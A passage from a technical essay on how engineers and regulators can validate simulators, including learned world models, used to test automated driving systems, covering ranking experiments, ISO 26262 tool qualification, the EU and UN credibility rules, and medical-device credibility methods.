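Premise 3 requires the simulator to be validated for everything the tested system might do. Engineers can reject this premise by making narrower claims for the simulator. They might qualify the simulator only for lane-keeping on dry motorways, or use it only to find failures that they then reproduce on a track. Wagner and colleagues take this approach to simulations that nobody can validate as a whole. Their method verifies the use of simulation within one assessment process.

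A simulator could also rank driving systems correctly even if its scores are wrong, for example if it underestimates every system by the same amount. Ariq and Ahmad tested this idea on two standard tasks with simulated bodies, cheetah-run and walker-walk. They trained 45 policies for each task and a learned model of each environment, and used the original physics engine in place of reality. Their reported rank correlations imply that the learned model ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly on cheetah-run and 90% on walker-walk. Its scores were less accurate. On walker-walk, the highest true score was 171, but the model's highest prediction was 136.5.

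The rankings were less useful for choosing the best policy. On walker-walk, the normalised gap between the best policy and the model's top-ranked policy grew from 0.047 to 0.083 when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32. A larger pool is more likely to contain a policy that the model greatly overrates. On cheetah-run, the gap was negligible for both pool sizes.

Ariq and Ahmad also trained ten policies per task further inside the learned model. The policies' real scores fell by an average of 22 points on one task and 29 on the other, although their predicted scores did not rise on average. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns of the related danger that a policy trained in a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors. It concludes that a model with such weaknesses may still be useful for ranking policies over short periods but unsafe for training them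 unsupervised. This matters for a company that trains and tests in the same simulator, as Waymo does, because training can push the driving system towards situations where the simulator is wrong.

A narrower claim still needs evidence, and even a ranking can take many runs to confirm. Ariq and Ahmad's procedure declares one policy better than another only when held-out runs in the physics engine support it, so a poor learned model wastes runs but doesn't invalidate the result. With 64 such runs, the procedure reached a certified decision in 13% of cases on cheetah-run and in none on walker-walk. Even when a ranking is certified, the best system may still be unsafe.

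Engineers must also notice when a test goes beyond the claim, and Oefinger and colleagues suggest two tools for detecting this. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, but the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A new driving policy can break this assumption just when engineers need the warning. The other tool is to train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but this adds more learned artefacts, which may all be wrong in the same way. Narrowing the claim therefore makes the loop smaller but doesn't end it unless engineers can check the claim's limits by other means.

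### Checking simple properties without learning

Premise 1 is false for properties simple enough for engineers to prove or calculate without a simulator. Suppose a car must be able to stop before any stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres. A short program can reject any planned path that leaves less room, even if a neural network proposed the path.

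Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed a much fuller set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as their own answer to the problem of validating simulators. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules that engineers can verify without tracing every possible future. It is meant to ensure that the car's decisions never cause an accident, although a car hemmed in on all sides can't prevent others from hitting it. roboticlab.eu's *Open issues of validating AI components* calls this approach an "anti-spec", because it specifies what a system must avoid when nobody can specify everything it should do. The page also says that early work by Intel led to an industry standard in this area, IEEE 2846.

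The rules depend on the locations of obstacles, which usually come from a learned perception system. If that system misses a lorry, the program will approve a path into it. Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks each path the Driver proposes. But Waymo lists signals for checking paths among the outputs of its foundation model, so the layer may share some of the Driver's errors.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent sensing subsystems detect each object. They estimate that engineers could then validate the sensing on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. If each of two subsystems had a dangerous failure once in 100,000 hours and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. If the failures had a correlation of just 0.1, both would fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, far more often than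 the target allows.

A driving system could also follow every rule but confuse human drivers, and so be involved in many accidents it wasn't to blame for. To estimate how many, engineers would again need real traffic or a simulator of human behaviour.

### Combining different validators

Premise 5 requires engineers to validate a validator before they count its results. Some philosophers reject a similar demand for simulations in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claus Beisbart argues that people may trust simulations as they trust their senses or other people's testimony, without checking them first. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado reply that complex simulations, or the ways developers combine their parts, are often new and untested. Their reply seems especially strong for a newly trained world model.

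A more cautious way to reject premise 5 is to use several unvalidated validators with different weaknesses and give weight to their agreement. Mahran shows formally how a group can do better than any of its members. Suppose one checker uses camera images and can tell a red light from a green one, but not a painted obstacle from a real one. Another uses lidar and can tell the obstacles apart but not the lights. Together they can distinguish all four combinations of light and obstacle. A third checker improves the group only if it separates two cases that neither of the others can. A second camera-based checker with the same limits would add nothing, however accurate it was.

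Mahran's result concerns which cases the group can tell apart, but the group may distinguish two cases and still judge both wrongly. Its members may also agree because they share a flaw, so engineers still have to test the group on known faults, as they would a pair of simulators.

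## Qualification through shared development practices

To address the repeated loop, Gruyer and colleagues at PRISSMA propose that developers build a simulator with all the best practices they apply to the AI system it tests, then assess how severe and how frequent the consequences of its errors would be. These practices are ordinary in safety engineering and include written requirements, managed data, test data that the developers haven't seen, version records, change control, and review by people outside the team.

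The proposal is attractive because it needs no learned validator. People can read a requirements document, look up which recordings went into a training set, and check who approved a change. But this evidence is about how developers made the simulator, and it's less clear how much it helps people judge whether the simulated world is accurate.

### The simulator as a product of its own

Systems engineers call whatever they are designing the "system of interest". A driverless car is the system of interest for the team building it, but the team building the simulator treats the simulator as the system of interest and the car as part of the simulator's environment.

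Gruyer and colleagues describe the result as nested V processes. In a V-shaped process, engineers work down from the requirements for a whole product to the design of its parts. They build the parts, then work back up, testing each level against its requirements. A car has one V for the vehicle and smaller ones for subsystems such as perception. The simulator also has its own V, and its engineers must state which system it supports and at which level.

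Suppose the perception team needs to know whether the car can detect a pedestrian 50 metres away at night. The team could require that the distance at which a reference detector first finds the pedestrian differ by no more than 2 metres between simulated and real images. Unlike a requirement for "realistic night images", this can be tested. Much of the benefit of nesting comes from having to write testable requirements.

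Teams often skip this work. Gruyer and colleagues point out that a product's buyers have no interest in the tools behind it, so companies usually underestimate the budget for those tools. Developers also need a simulator early, often before a suitable one exists. Their report gives the example of a spreadsheet full of macros that becomes critical to a company and costs more to maintain than it did to develop. A world model that a research group trained for a demonstration could become critical and expensive to maintain in the same way.

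The simulator depends on labelling tools, training software and cameras, each of which could have its own V nested inside the simulator's. Unlike a chain of learned validators, this chain soon reaches equipment that engineers can check with a test chart or a ruler.

### The W-shaped process from aviation

The V has no obvious place for training a network. In a project that ran from 2019 to 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight-control software, added a second dip to the V for data and learning, which makes it a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out its steps. For a network that draws camera images in a simulator, they would be:

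1. Engineers write requirements for the network, such as the 2-metre limit above.
2. They collect and label separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
3. Before training, they choose the metrics, the candidate designs, the rule for selecting among them, and the hardware and software.
4. They train the candidates, compare them on the validation data, and keep one.
5. They run that model on the test data and record how well it generalises and where it fails.
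6. They convert the model to run on the simulator's computers, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits to gain speed.
7. They check the converted model again, because conversion can change the images.
8. Independent reviewers check that the team used each dataset only for its proper purpose and that the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers test the complete system against its requirements.

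Gruyer and colleagues would apply the W-model only to a simulator's trained parts. Engineered code, such as the equations for vehicle motion, would still follow the V-model.

The W needs some adaptation for simulators. Cima and colleagues wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as whether an image contains an aircraft. When a generative simulator predicts what a cyclist does next, many answers are acceptable, but the recording contains only one. Step 3 requires a metric for this but doesn't supply one, so a team could follow all nine steps and still measure the wrong thing.

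### Test data and changes

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), requires separate datasets for development, the developers' own tests, and verification. The people who collect the verification data try to find realistic ways to make the model fail, and they hide the data from the developers. Otherwise, the developers could produce a model that handles those particular examples but fails on similar ones.

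A simulator needs more coverage than a system that only recognises things, because it also has to predict what follows from the tested car's actions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that covers 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. For a simulator, just ten possible actions would raise that number to 168,560.

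A company that uses the same practices to develop an AI system and its simulator can still mix their data. Suppose it sets aside 1,000 recorded drives to test its driving system, but the simulator team trains the simulator on them. If the driving team then improves its system in that simulator, the system has indirectly learned from its test data. The final test is no longer fair, even though each team kept its own training and test data separate. The company therefore needs a single register of recordings that covers both products.

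AMLAS also requires a log of the decisions behind each dataset. If the data come from a simulator, Hawkins and colleagues want developers to record the simulator's configuration. They add that the simulator might need its own assurance process, similar to tool qualification in aviation.

To repeat a run, engineers need version control for the network's weights, the scene and the random seed as well as the code. Sometimes they also need the same hardware. Gruyer and colleagues explain that computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Processors working in parallel can vary the order from run to run.

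Changes are a bigger problem for a learned part, because retraining a network to improve its wet roads may also change how it draws pedestrians in dry weather. *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process*, another PRISSMA report, by Marliere, Habib and colleagues, lists diagnosis, correction, and a demonstration that nothing else has got worse for AI-based software in vehicles. For a retrained simulator, that demonstration means repeating the old tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

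### Tool qualification in ISO 26262, step by step

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Part 8 of the 2018 edition has a clause on confidence in software tools. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022), a guide from a chip maker, explains how this clause applies to tools for machine learning.

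Engineers first describe how they will use the tool, because its classification can depend on that use. They then determine its tool impact, which is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise.

The next criterion is tool error detection, which is how likely the team is to prevent or notice a malfunction and its wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. Guo compares a faulty code generator, whose output very likely wouldn't compile, with a faulty program for training image classifiers. Guo recommends TD3 for the training program because examining the resulting network would reveal almost nothing.

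Impact and detection together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. With TI2, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3. The name is misleading because a higher number means that the use requires more evidence about the tool.

For TCL2 and TCL3, engineers must qualify the tool. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) outlines the four methods:

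- confidence from earlier use of the tool
- an assessment of the process by which its makers developed it
- validation, in which engineers test the tool against its requirements
- development of the tool in compliance with a safety standard.

The choice also depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the most demanding. For a TCL3 tool and an ASIL D requirement, the standard highly recommends validation, development to a safety standard, or both. For ASIL A and B, it recommends earlier use and process assessment more strongly than those two methods.

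### Classifying a neural camera simulator

Suppose a network generates the camera images used to test whether a car brakes for pedestrians at night, and that this requirement is rated ASIL D. If the network malfunctions by drawing dark clothing too brightly, the car will detect simulated pedestrians sooner than real ones, and the tests will miss a dangerous fault. The classification depends on how the team uses the results.

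| Use of the simulator | Impact | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks during development, with full tests on real cameras before every release | TI1 | not needed | TCL1 |
| Simulated verdicts replace track tests at night | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Simulated verdicts replace most track tests, and engineers repeat a planned sample on the track | TI2 | TD2, if the sample would probably reveal the error | TCL2 |

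Guo reasons similarly about simulators of the chip that runs a trained network. Such a simulator has a low impact if engineers repeat the verification on the real chip, and a high impact if it replaces part of that verification.

Replacing track tests with simulation gives TD3 because people are unlikely to notice the error. A slightly bright coat looks plausible, and the team has no later test that would expose it. Guo suggests that a team can sometimes improve a training tool's detection class by using many more images for training and testing. This helps if the old set was too small, but more images from the same fleet may have the same gaps. Track tests are a better reason to claim TD2, though they reduce the savings from simulation.

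In the TCL3 case, the team could consider all four qualification methods, but each is harder to apply to a learned simulator. A record of earlier use supports only the version that was used, and retraining produces a new version. A process assessment can show that the team followed the W-shaped process, but not that the simulator gives coats the right brightness. Developing the network to a safety standard requires a suitable standard, and the established ones are meant for code written by people.

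Validation can address the error directly if the simulator's requirements refer to the real world. If they require only that the same inputs always produce the same image, a simulator that draws every coat too brightly can pass. The team needs a requirement like the 2-metre limit, and photographs of real people at night to check whether the simulator meets it.

Engineers must also decide how many tests are enough. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* reports qualifying an existing tool with a test set, on the view that a subset of cases is enough to prove its accuracy. This view is easier to defend for a tool that applies the same explicit rules to every input than for a neural network. A network that draws 500 coats correctly may still get the next one wrong, especially if that coat is made of a material that was rare in the training data.

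### What ISO/PAS 8800 and DO-330 add

ISO 26262 covers software tools in general, so it applies to learned simulators. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024), first published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 to AI and covers the AI elements of systems on board a vehicle. A simulator is not on board, so it counts only as a tool.

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI development tools, with separate parts on frameworks for developing AI, tools that support the AI safety life cycle, and principles for training and evaluating models from data. A learned simulator could count as a tool that supports the life cycle, and its developers could borrow the training principles. The specification also has a part on virtual versus physical testing, but none of its headings is about learned simulators. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast,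 for detailed requirements on process or product characteristics. Developers therefore have to make an argument for their own project.

ISO/PAS 8800 draws more attention to tools. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the focus of safety work shifts from the implementation to the data and tooling. It also objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Anyone deciding how accurate a simulator must be faces the same gap, because the simulator's tolerable error depends on the vehicle's acceptable risk.

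Aviation's guidance on software tools, DO-330, dates from 2011, before developers were training neural simulators of this kind. According to *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026), it recommends certifying a tool when the correctness of its output isn't clear from the output alone, and generated video fits that description well. DO-330 has five qualification levels, and the requirements are generally lighter for a tool that can only fail to detect an error than for one that can put an error into the aircraft's software. A simulator used only for testing would normally have the lighter requirements. If developers also use it to train the system under test, it can put errors into the product, so there is a strong case for stricter requirements.

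Under both ISO 26262 and DO-330, a tool's user is responsible for qualifying it. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that qualification applies to one specific application, and that a supplier can help by providing a kit of requirements, instructions, known error messages and test reports. A supplier of a learned simulator would also need to describe the training data, because the user can't otherwise judge whether that data covers their application.

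### What one simulator's certificate covers

Several companies sell driving simulators with an ISO 26262 certificate, including the Hungarian company aiMotive, which makes aiSim. Robotics & Automation News (2020) reported aiSim's first certification, to TCL3, by the German inspection company TÜV Nord. In July 2024, aiMotive (2024) announced that TÜV Nord had certified the next generation, aiSim 5, for development up to ASIL D.

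According to aiMotive, the certificate covers 33 customer use cases for scenario-based verification and validation, including simulation of the major sensor types and all the interfaces customers use to connect other tools and models. The certification emphasises the simulator's physics-based aspects, its complete determinism, and a development process that complies with ISO 26262 from end to end. Determinism means that the same test gives the same result every time, which helps engineers find faults. A deterministic simulator can still be inaccurate, for example by always drawing coats too brightly.

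The announcement quotes an aiMotive executive saying that the company aimed for a tool that "closely correlates with real-world testing", but it gives no figure for the difference between simulated and real sensor data. Applied Intuition (2021) gives more detail about what inspectors look at, reporting that TÜV Nord evaluated the development process, requirements, implementation, and verification and validation process of its simulator, Simian. TCL3, which the company calls the highest confidence level, means that Simian met the requirements for uses in which the team is least likely to notice a tool's mistakes. Readers could easily mistake it for a grade for accuracy.

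Suppliers are now adding learned parts to certified products. Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *Simulation brings physical realism into virtual worlds* (2026) presents aiSim 6 as ISO 26262-certified and credits its neural reconstruction with "eliminating the domain gap" between physical and virtual worlds. A PR Newswire release calls sensor data from reconstructed Korean roads "indistinguishable from the original footage". These are promotional claims, and the 2024 description of the certificate doesn't mention neural reconstruction. Before relying on such scenes, a customer should check that the certificate names the version and use case.

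Customers can also connect uncertified models to a certified simulator. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) distinguishes the quality of a single simulation model from that of several models working together. If a customer adds a learned pedestrian model to aiSim, the certificate can show that the interface works as specified, but the customer still needs separate evidence for the combined simulation.

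### Good process and a wrong world

The main objection to relying on development practices is that a careful team can build an inaccurate simulator. The certificate for CodeSonar, CodeSecure's program for finding faults in source code, states that the requirements the tool met are intended to protect against "systematic errors of design by the manufacturer" (CodeSecure, 2023). This standard is sensible for a code checker because the rules of the programming language determine what the code means, but a simulator may have to reproduce something like the behavior of a tired cyclist, which no such rules determine.

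Audits have a similar limit. Marliere and colleagues stress that an audit certifies the evidence that the provider documents. In the procedure they describe for AI-based vehicle systems, two people carry out the main audit in three to four days. In that time they could check that a simulator team kept proper records of 20,000 hours of footage, but they couldn't watch all the footage themselves.

Marliere and colleagues also hold that performance tests do not prove safety on their own. This is the best argument for process evidence, because test results are hard to use without records. Suppose a team has 40,000 stored runs and a track test shows that version 12 of its network makes wet roads look too dark. If the records show that 3,000 runs used version 12 on wet roads, the team can withdraw those verdicts and repeat the runs. Without records, all 40,000 are in doubt, and the team can't tell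 whether an earlier comparison with reality applies to the current version.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), test results have value in a safety case only if they come with documented validation of the tools and models used. The paper does not specify how to validate them. Vehicle regulators try to fill this gap with credibility assessments.

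Shared practices can also give an AI system and its simulator the same blind spots. Suppose a company's labelling guide tells annotators to skip people who are mostly hidden behind parked vans. The driving system then doesn't learn to detect these people, and the simulator doesn't learn to draw them. Reviewers who check both products against the guide would find no fault. This common-cause error comes from the process itself, so following the guide more carefully would only make the error more consistent.

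A company can reduce this risk by having both teams follow the same development practices without sharing documents. Both teams would still need requirements, hidden test data and change control. But the simulator team would write its own labelling guide and list of hazards, starting the list from accident reports instead of the driving team's list. Reviewers would then compare the two lists and investigate any hazard that appears on only one.

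## Credibility for a stated use, as regulators ask for it

Process evidence shows how a team built its simulator. Before approving a driverless car, a regulator also needs to know whether the simulated results are accurate enough to support that decision. For example, a simulator that predicts stopping distances to within a metre can show that a car stops 10 metres short of a pedestrian, but not that it stops half a metre short. Regulators therefore accept a simulator for a stated use rather than in general.

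A credibility assessment is the structured collection of evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for its intended use. Written methods differ in their wording and order, but they share most of these steps, shown here for a simulator of braking on wet roads:

1. **State the use.** The team will use the simulator to show that the car stops for a pedestrian from speeds of up to 50 km/h on wet asphalt.
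2. **Rate the consequence of a wrong result.** If the simulator underestimates stopping distances, the car could hit somebody, and no later test would reveal the error.
3. **Set accuracy requirements.** Simulated and real stopping distances may differ by no more than 1 metre.
4. **Compare with measurements.** Engineers brake the real car 30 times on a wet track and simulate the same stops.
5. **Quantify uncertainty.** They estimate how far the results could be out, given what they don't know about tyre wear or water depth. If the answer is 1 metre, a simulated stop counts as a pass only if the car stops at least 1 metre short.
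6. **Declare limits.** The result holds for these tyres, these speeds and this depth of water, and says nothing about ice.

The team should set the accuracy requirement before making the comparison. Otherwise, it could choose whatever tolerance the simulator happens to meet.

### What EU law requires

In the EU, a member state's authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Annex III, Part 4 covers the credibility assessment of the manufacturer's "virtual toolchain", the combination of simulation tools it uses to validate the driving system. The assessment must define "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". This declared range of permitted uses may be wider than the range of conditions covered by a learned simulator's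 training data.

The manufacturer sets out its evidence in a "simulation handbook". It must explain its modelling assumptions, list the scenarios it used for validation, and justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results. It must also store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification. Engineers have to check the code for numerical flaws and find out which parameters affect the results most. They then compare the simulator with reality, using measures such as detection rates, speeds over time, or the time left before a collision.

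To assess uncertainty, engineers estimate how wrong the model's inputs, parameters and structure could be, and how much these errors together could affect the results. The manufacturer then adds safety margins to match. One suggested way to estimate uncertainty in the model's structure is to compare the outputs of different modelling approaches.

Under the regulation, how closely assessors examine a tool depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. This approach is derived from ISO 26262, the source of the tool confidence levels. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides about those in between. Part 4 sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer has to propose one and defend it.

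The authority judges the documents and can choose to carry out physical tests of the complete toolchain. The wording is unclear about who judges the expertise of the manufacturer's simulation team. The authority "may not substitute its judgment" on this "with that of the manufacturer", which literally forbids it from deferring to the manufacturer. But the preceding sentence bases the decision on the manufacturer's own demonstration, so the drafters may have meant to forbid the authority from overriding the manufacturer.

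Part 4 applies to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so it covers learned simulators even though it never mentions them. It defines a model parameter as a value that engineers can't observe directly and must infer from real-world data. A neural network's weights fit this definition, which makes some requirements awkward. Engineers must identify the most critical parameters, for example by changing them slightly, and describe the uncertainty of those they can't determine exactly. They can do this for the handful of parameters in the Intelligent Driver Model, but for a network with millions of weights, they would learn more by varying its inputs, such as the speed of the car behind.

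Other requirements suit learned models well. If a model's results vary randomly, engineers must measure the variation and be able to repeat a run exactly. A team with good version control can do both for a learned traffic model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules on 3 March 2026 but left Part 4 unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, so that authorities can approve such cars in unlimited numbers. The earlier scheme limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type a year, so an error in one simulator could now affect many more cars. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, has published an interpretation of the regulation, with an appendix of technical guidance on assessing virtual toolchains.

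### What the UN rules add

The United Nations has two routes for international vehicle rules. Countries that apply a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. Under a 1998 agreement, countries establish a global technical regulation, and each then begins its own process for adopting it, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator.)

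Rules for automated driving now exist as both a global technical regulation and a draft UN Regulation. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) report that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted both on 24 June 2026 and that the global technical regulation is No. 26. The draft, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

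Under the new rules, manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria", in the words of UN News (2026). Elliot London works for rFpro, a company that sells driving simulation. According to London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to state a toolchain's scope, limits and assumptions, estimate its uncertainty and numerical error, and explain differences between simulated and real results. A late proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), was to insert a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. (GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks vehicle rules.)

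These requirements resemble the EU's, but the UN rules put more weight on the argument as a whole. The session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe both texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of Regulation 185, which require assessors to verify that virtual, track and road tests together cover enough of the operational design domain (ODD), and manufacturers to explain the metrics and targets they used to decide what is enough.

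Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a reason to emphasise these paragraphs. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy. A team could simulate every combination of weather, road and speed in the ODD with unrealistic pedestrians who always wait for the car.

Regulators judge whether a toolchain is suitable, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal explaining that part of the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow these tests to be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. If regulators use the manufacturer's toolchain, its errors would also affect their results.

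GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a working paper that clarifies the draft UN global regulation's statement on the use of AI. But the paragraphs on coverage that Foretellix quotes do not distinguish between learned and engineered simulators. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that UN working groups plan to submit a separate reference document on AI in June 2027.

More detail on evidence may come sooner, in a draft guide to the new rules that UN delegates could adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

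Regulators are extending the approach to other vehicles. A UN regulation on driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. In May 2026, delegates and industry representatives discussed virtual testing more widely across UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, which determine how much evidence is enough.

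### How medical-device rules scale the evidence

Medical-device engineers have a more explicit method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2018 as the standard V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar method in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which it finalised in 2023.

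Engineers begin with a "question of interest", the decision they have to make, and a "context of use", the model's exact role in that decision. They then rate the model's risk from its influence and the decision's consequence. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. When the risk is higher, engineers set more demanding goals for each aspect of credibility, such as the checks on the code, the quality of the comparison experiments, and how closely those experiments resemble the intended use.

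For example, a company might use a computer model of blood flowing through a pump to predict how many red blood cells the pump will damage.

| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which early designs to build and test with real blood | Low | Low, since a poor choice wastes time | Basic code checks and a comparison with one published experiment |
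| Replacing some of the blood tests for a pump that supports patients for a few hours during surgery | Medium | Serious | Comparisons with blood tests on a similar pump at several speeds |
| Replacing most of the blood tests for a pump that patients will depend on for months | High | Possibly fatal | Comparisons on the final design across its full range of speeds, with the uncertainty of both model and experiment |

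The equations could be the same in all three cases, but the company needs to know more about their errors in some cases than in others. The EU's driving rules use nearly the same two criteria, but only to sort tools into three groups. A carmaker could borrow the medical method to decide, for example, how many track tests to compare with a simulator that replaces most other track tests.

The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. But in January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about drugs, and it rates their risk by the same two components. Engineers can therefore rate the risk of a learned model in the usual way, though gathering evidence to match that risk is harder.

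### The steps applied to a learned traffic model

Suppose a manufacturer has trained a network to drive the cars around its automated car and wants to use the results for approval.

The manufacturer wants to use the simulator to estimate how often its car hits a vehicle that cuts in front of it on a dry motorway, at speeds of 80 to 120 km/h.

The model's influence is high because its simulated results would replace most of the track tests, and the consequence of an error is high because a collision at these speeds can kill. The model therefore needs a full assessment.

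**Accuracy requirements.** The team sets one requirement for how other drivers cut in and another for how they react to the automated car. The simulated share of cut-ins that leave a gap of less than 10 metres must be within half a percentage point of the real share. When the automated car brakes, the average simulated delay before the driver behind brakes must be within 0.2 seconds of the real average.

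**Comparison.** The team has 2,000 recorded cut-ins that it didn't use for training, and 40 of them (2%) left less than 10 metres. With so few close cut-ins, the real share could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 2.7%, which is too wide a range to check a tolerance of half a percentage point. To estimate the share to within a quarter of a point, the team would need about 12,000 recordings.

To estimate uncertainty, the team trains five copies of the network from different random starting weights and repeats the tests with each. If the copies give between 2 and 5 collisions per 10,000 cut-ins, it would be unwise to report fewer than 5. Because all five copies learned from the same recordings, the team also runs the tests with a rule-based traffic model.

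The results apply only to dry motorways in the countries where the team recorded data, at the stated speeds, and to this version of the network.

Most of this is ordinary work with data, and the team could do much the same for an engineered traffic model.

### Where the comparison with measurements fails

The simulator is hard to check when it generates a situation that nobody has recorded. In one simulated run, a van cuts in 8 metres ahead. The automated car brakes harder than any human driver in the recordings, and the lorry behind it swerves onto the hard shoulder. The team can't check whether a real lorry driver would have swerved, because the 2,000 held-out recordings show only how drivers reacted to the drivers who were in front of them.

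Engineers who use classical simulators also rely on results they haven't measured, often with good reason. If a braking model is accurate at 40 and 50 km/h, it is probably accurate at 47, because the same friction equation applies at all three speeds. The EU regulation depends on this kind of reasoning. It requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios that the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" outside them. It also describes verification as giving assurance that a simulator won't behave unrealistically for inputs nobody can test.

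A neural network has no friction equation that connects tested cases to untested ones. It may predict a sensible reaction to moderate braking and an absurd one to slightly harder braking, and checking the code wouldn't reveal this. A manufacturer could complete every section of the simulation handbook and still only be assuming that the network predicts as well in new situations as in recorded ones.

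A handwritten rule for how a startled lorry driver reacts also lacks support outside the recordings, because engineers can't derive the reaction from physics. They can at least read the rule and see what it will do in the new situation, even if they can't tell whether a real driver would do the same. The comparison therefore fails most clearly for human behaviour, and less clearly for a learned part whose output engineers can check against physics, such as a network that predicts tyre forces.

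Even a recording of the same situation would show only what one lorry driver did once, while the simulator has to reproduce how often drivers take each of several actions. To compare these frequencies, engineers have to group similar situations together and decide what counts as similar.

### Narrowing the gap with limits and sampling

A team can rely less on unrecorded situations by restricting what the simulator may generate. Foretellix describes the IEEE 2846 standard as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about how other road users might behave, such as how hard another car could brake or swerve. Engineers could use these assumptions as limits, and discard or inspect any run in which a simulated driver exceeds them.

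Limits of this kind catch only behaviour that is too wild. If every simulated lorry driver is too considerate, leaving plenty of room and braking gently, no driver exceeds a limit, and the automated car looks safer than it is. The team therefore also needs to compare frequencies, for example by checking that simulated drivers follow too closely as often as real ones do.

The team can test a sample of the situations that remain. It could pick 60 generated cut-ins at random from those in which the automated car narrowly avoided a collision, and recreate them on a test track with soft dummy vehicles. If the real car avoids a collision in all 60, the team can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 95% of the situations in that pool. The selection has to be random because an engineer picking cases by hand may avoid the strange ones. The result applies only to this version of the driving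 system.

On the track, engineers decide how the van and the lorry move. The test therefore shows whether the real car copes with those movements, but not whether a real lorry driver would make them. Hiring a driver for the lorry wouldn't help much, because a driver who expects something to happen isn't startled.

For human reactions, the best evidence comes from ordinary traffic. Before the car goes on sale, the team can predict how often drivers behind it will brake hard, then compare the prediction with what happens during supervised drives. The EU regulation also requires a yearly report after approval, in which the manufacturer must show that the car's safety on the road is consistent with the performance assessed before it went on sale. If it isn't, the simulator is one possible cause, but this evidence is available only after people have begun to use the car.

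The University of York argues that simulation and similar tests can show that a system copes with known triggering conditions (circumstances that could make it behave dangerously) but are less suited to unknown ones. It concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

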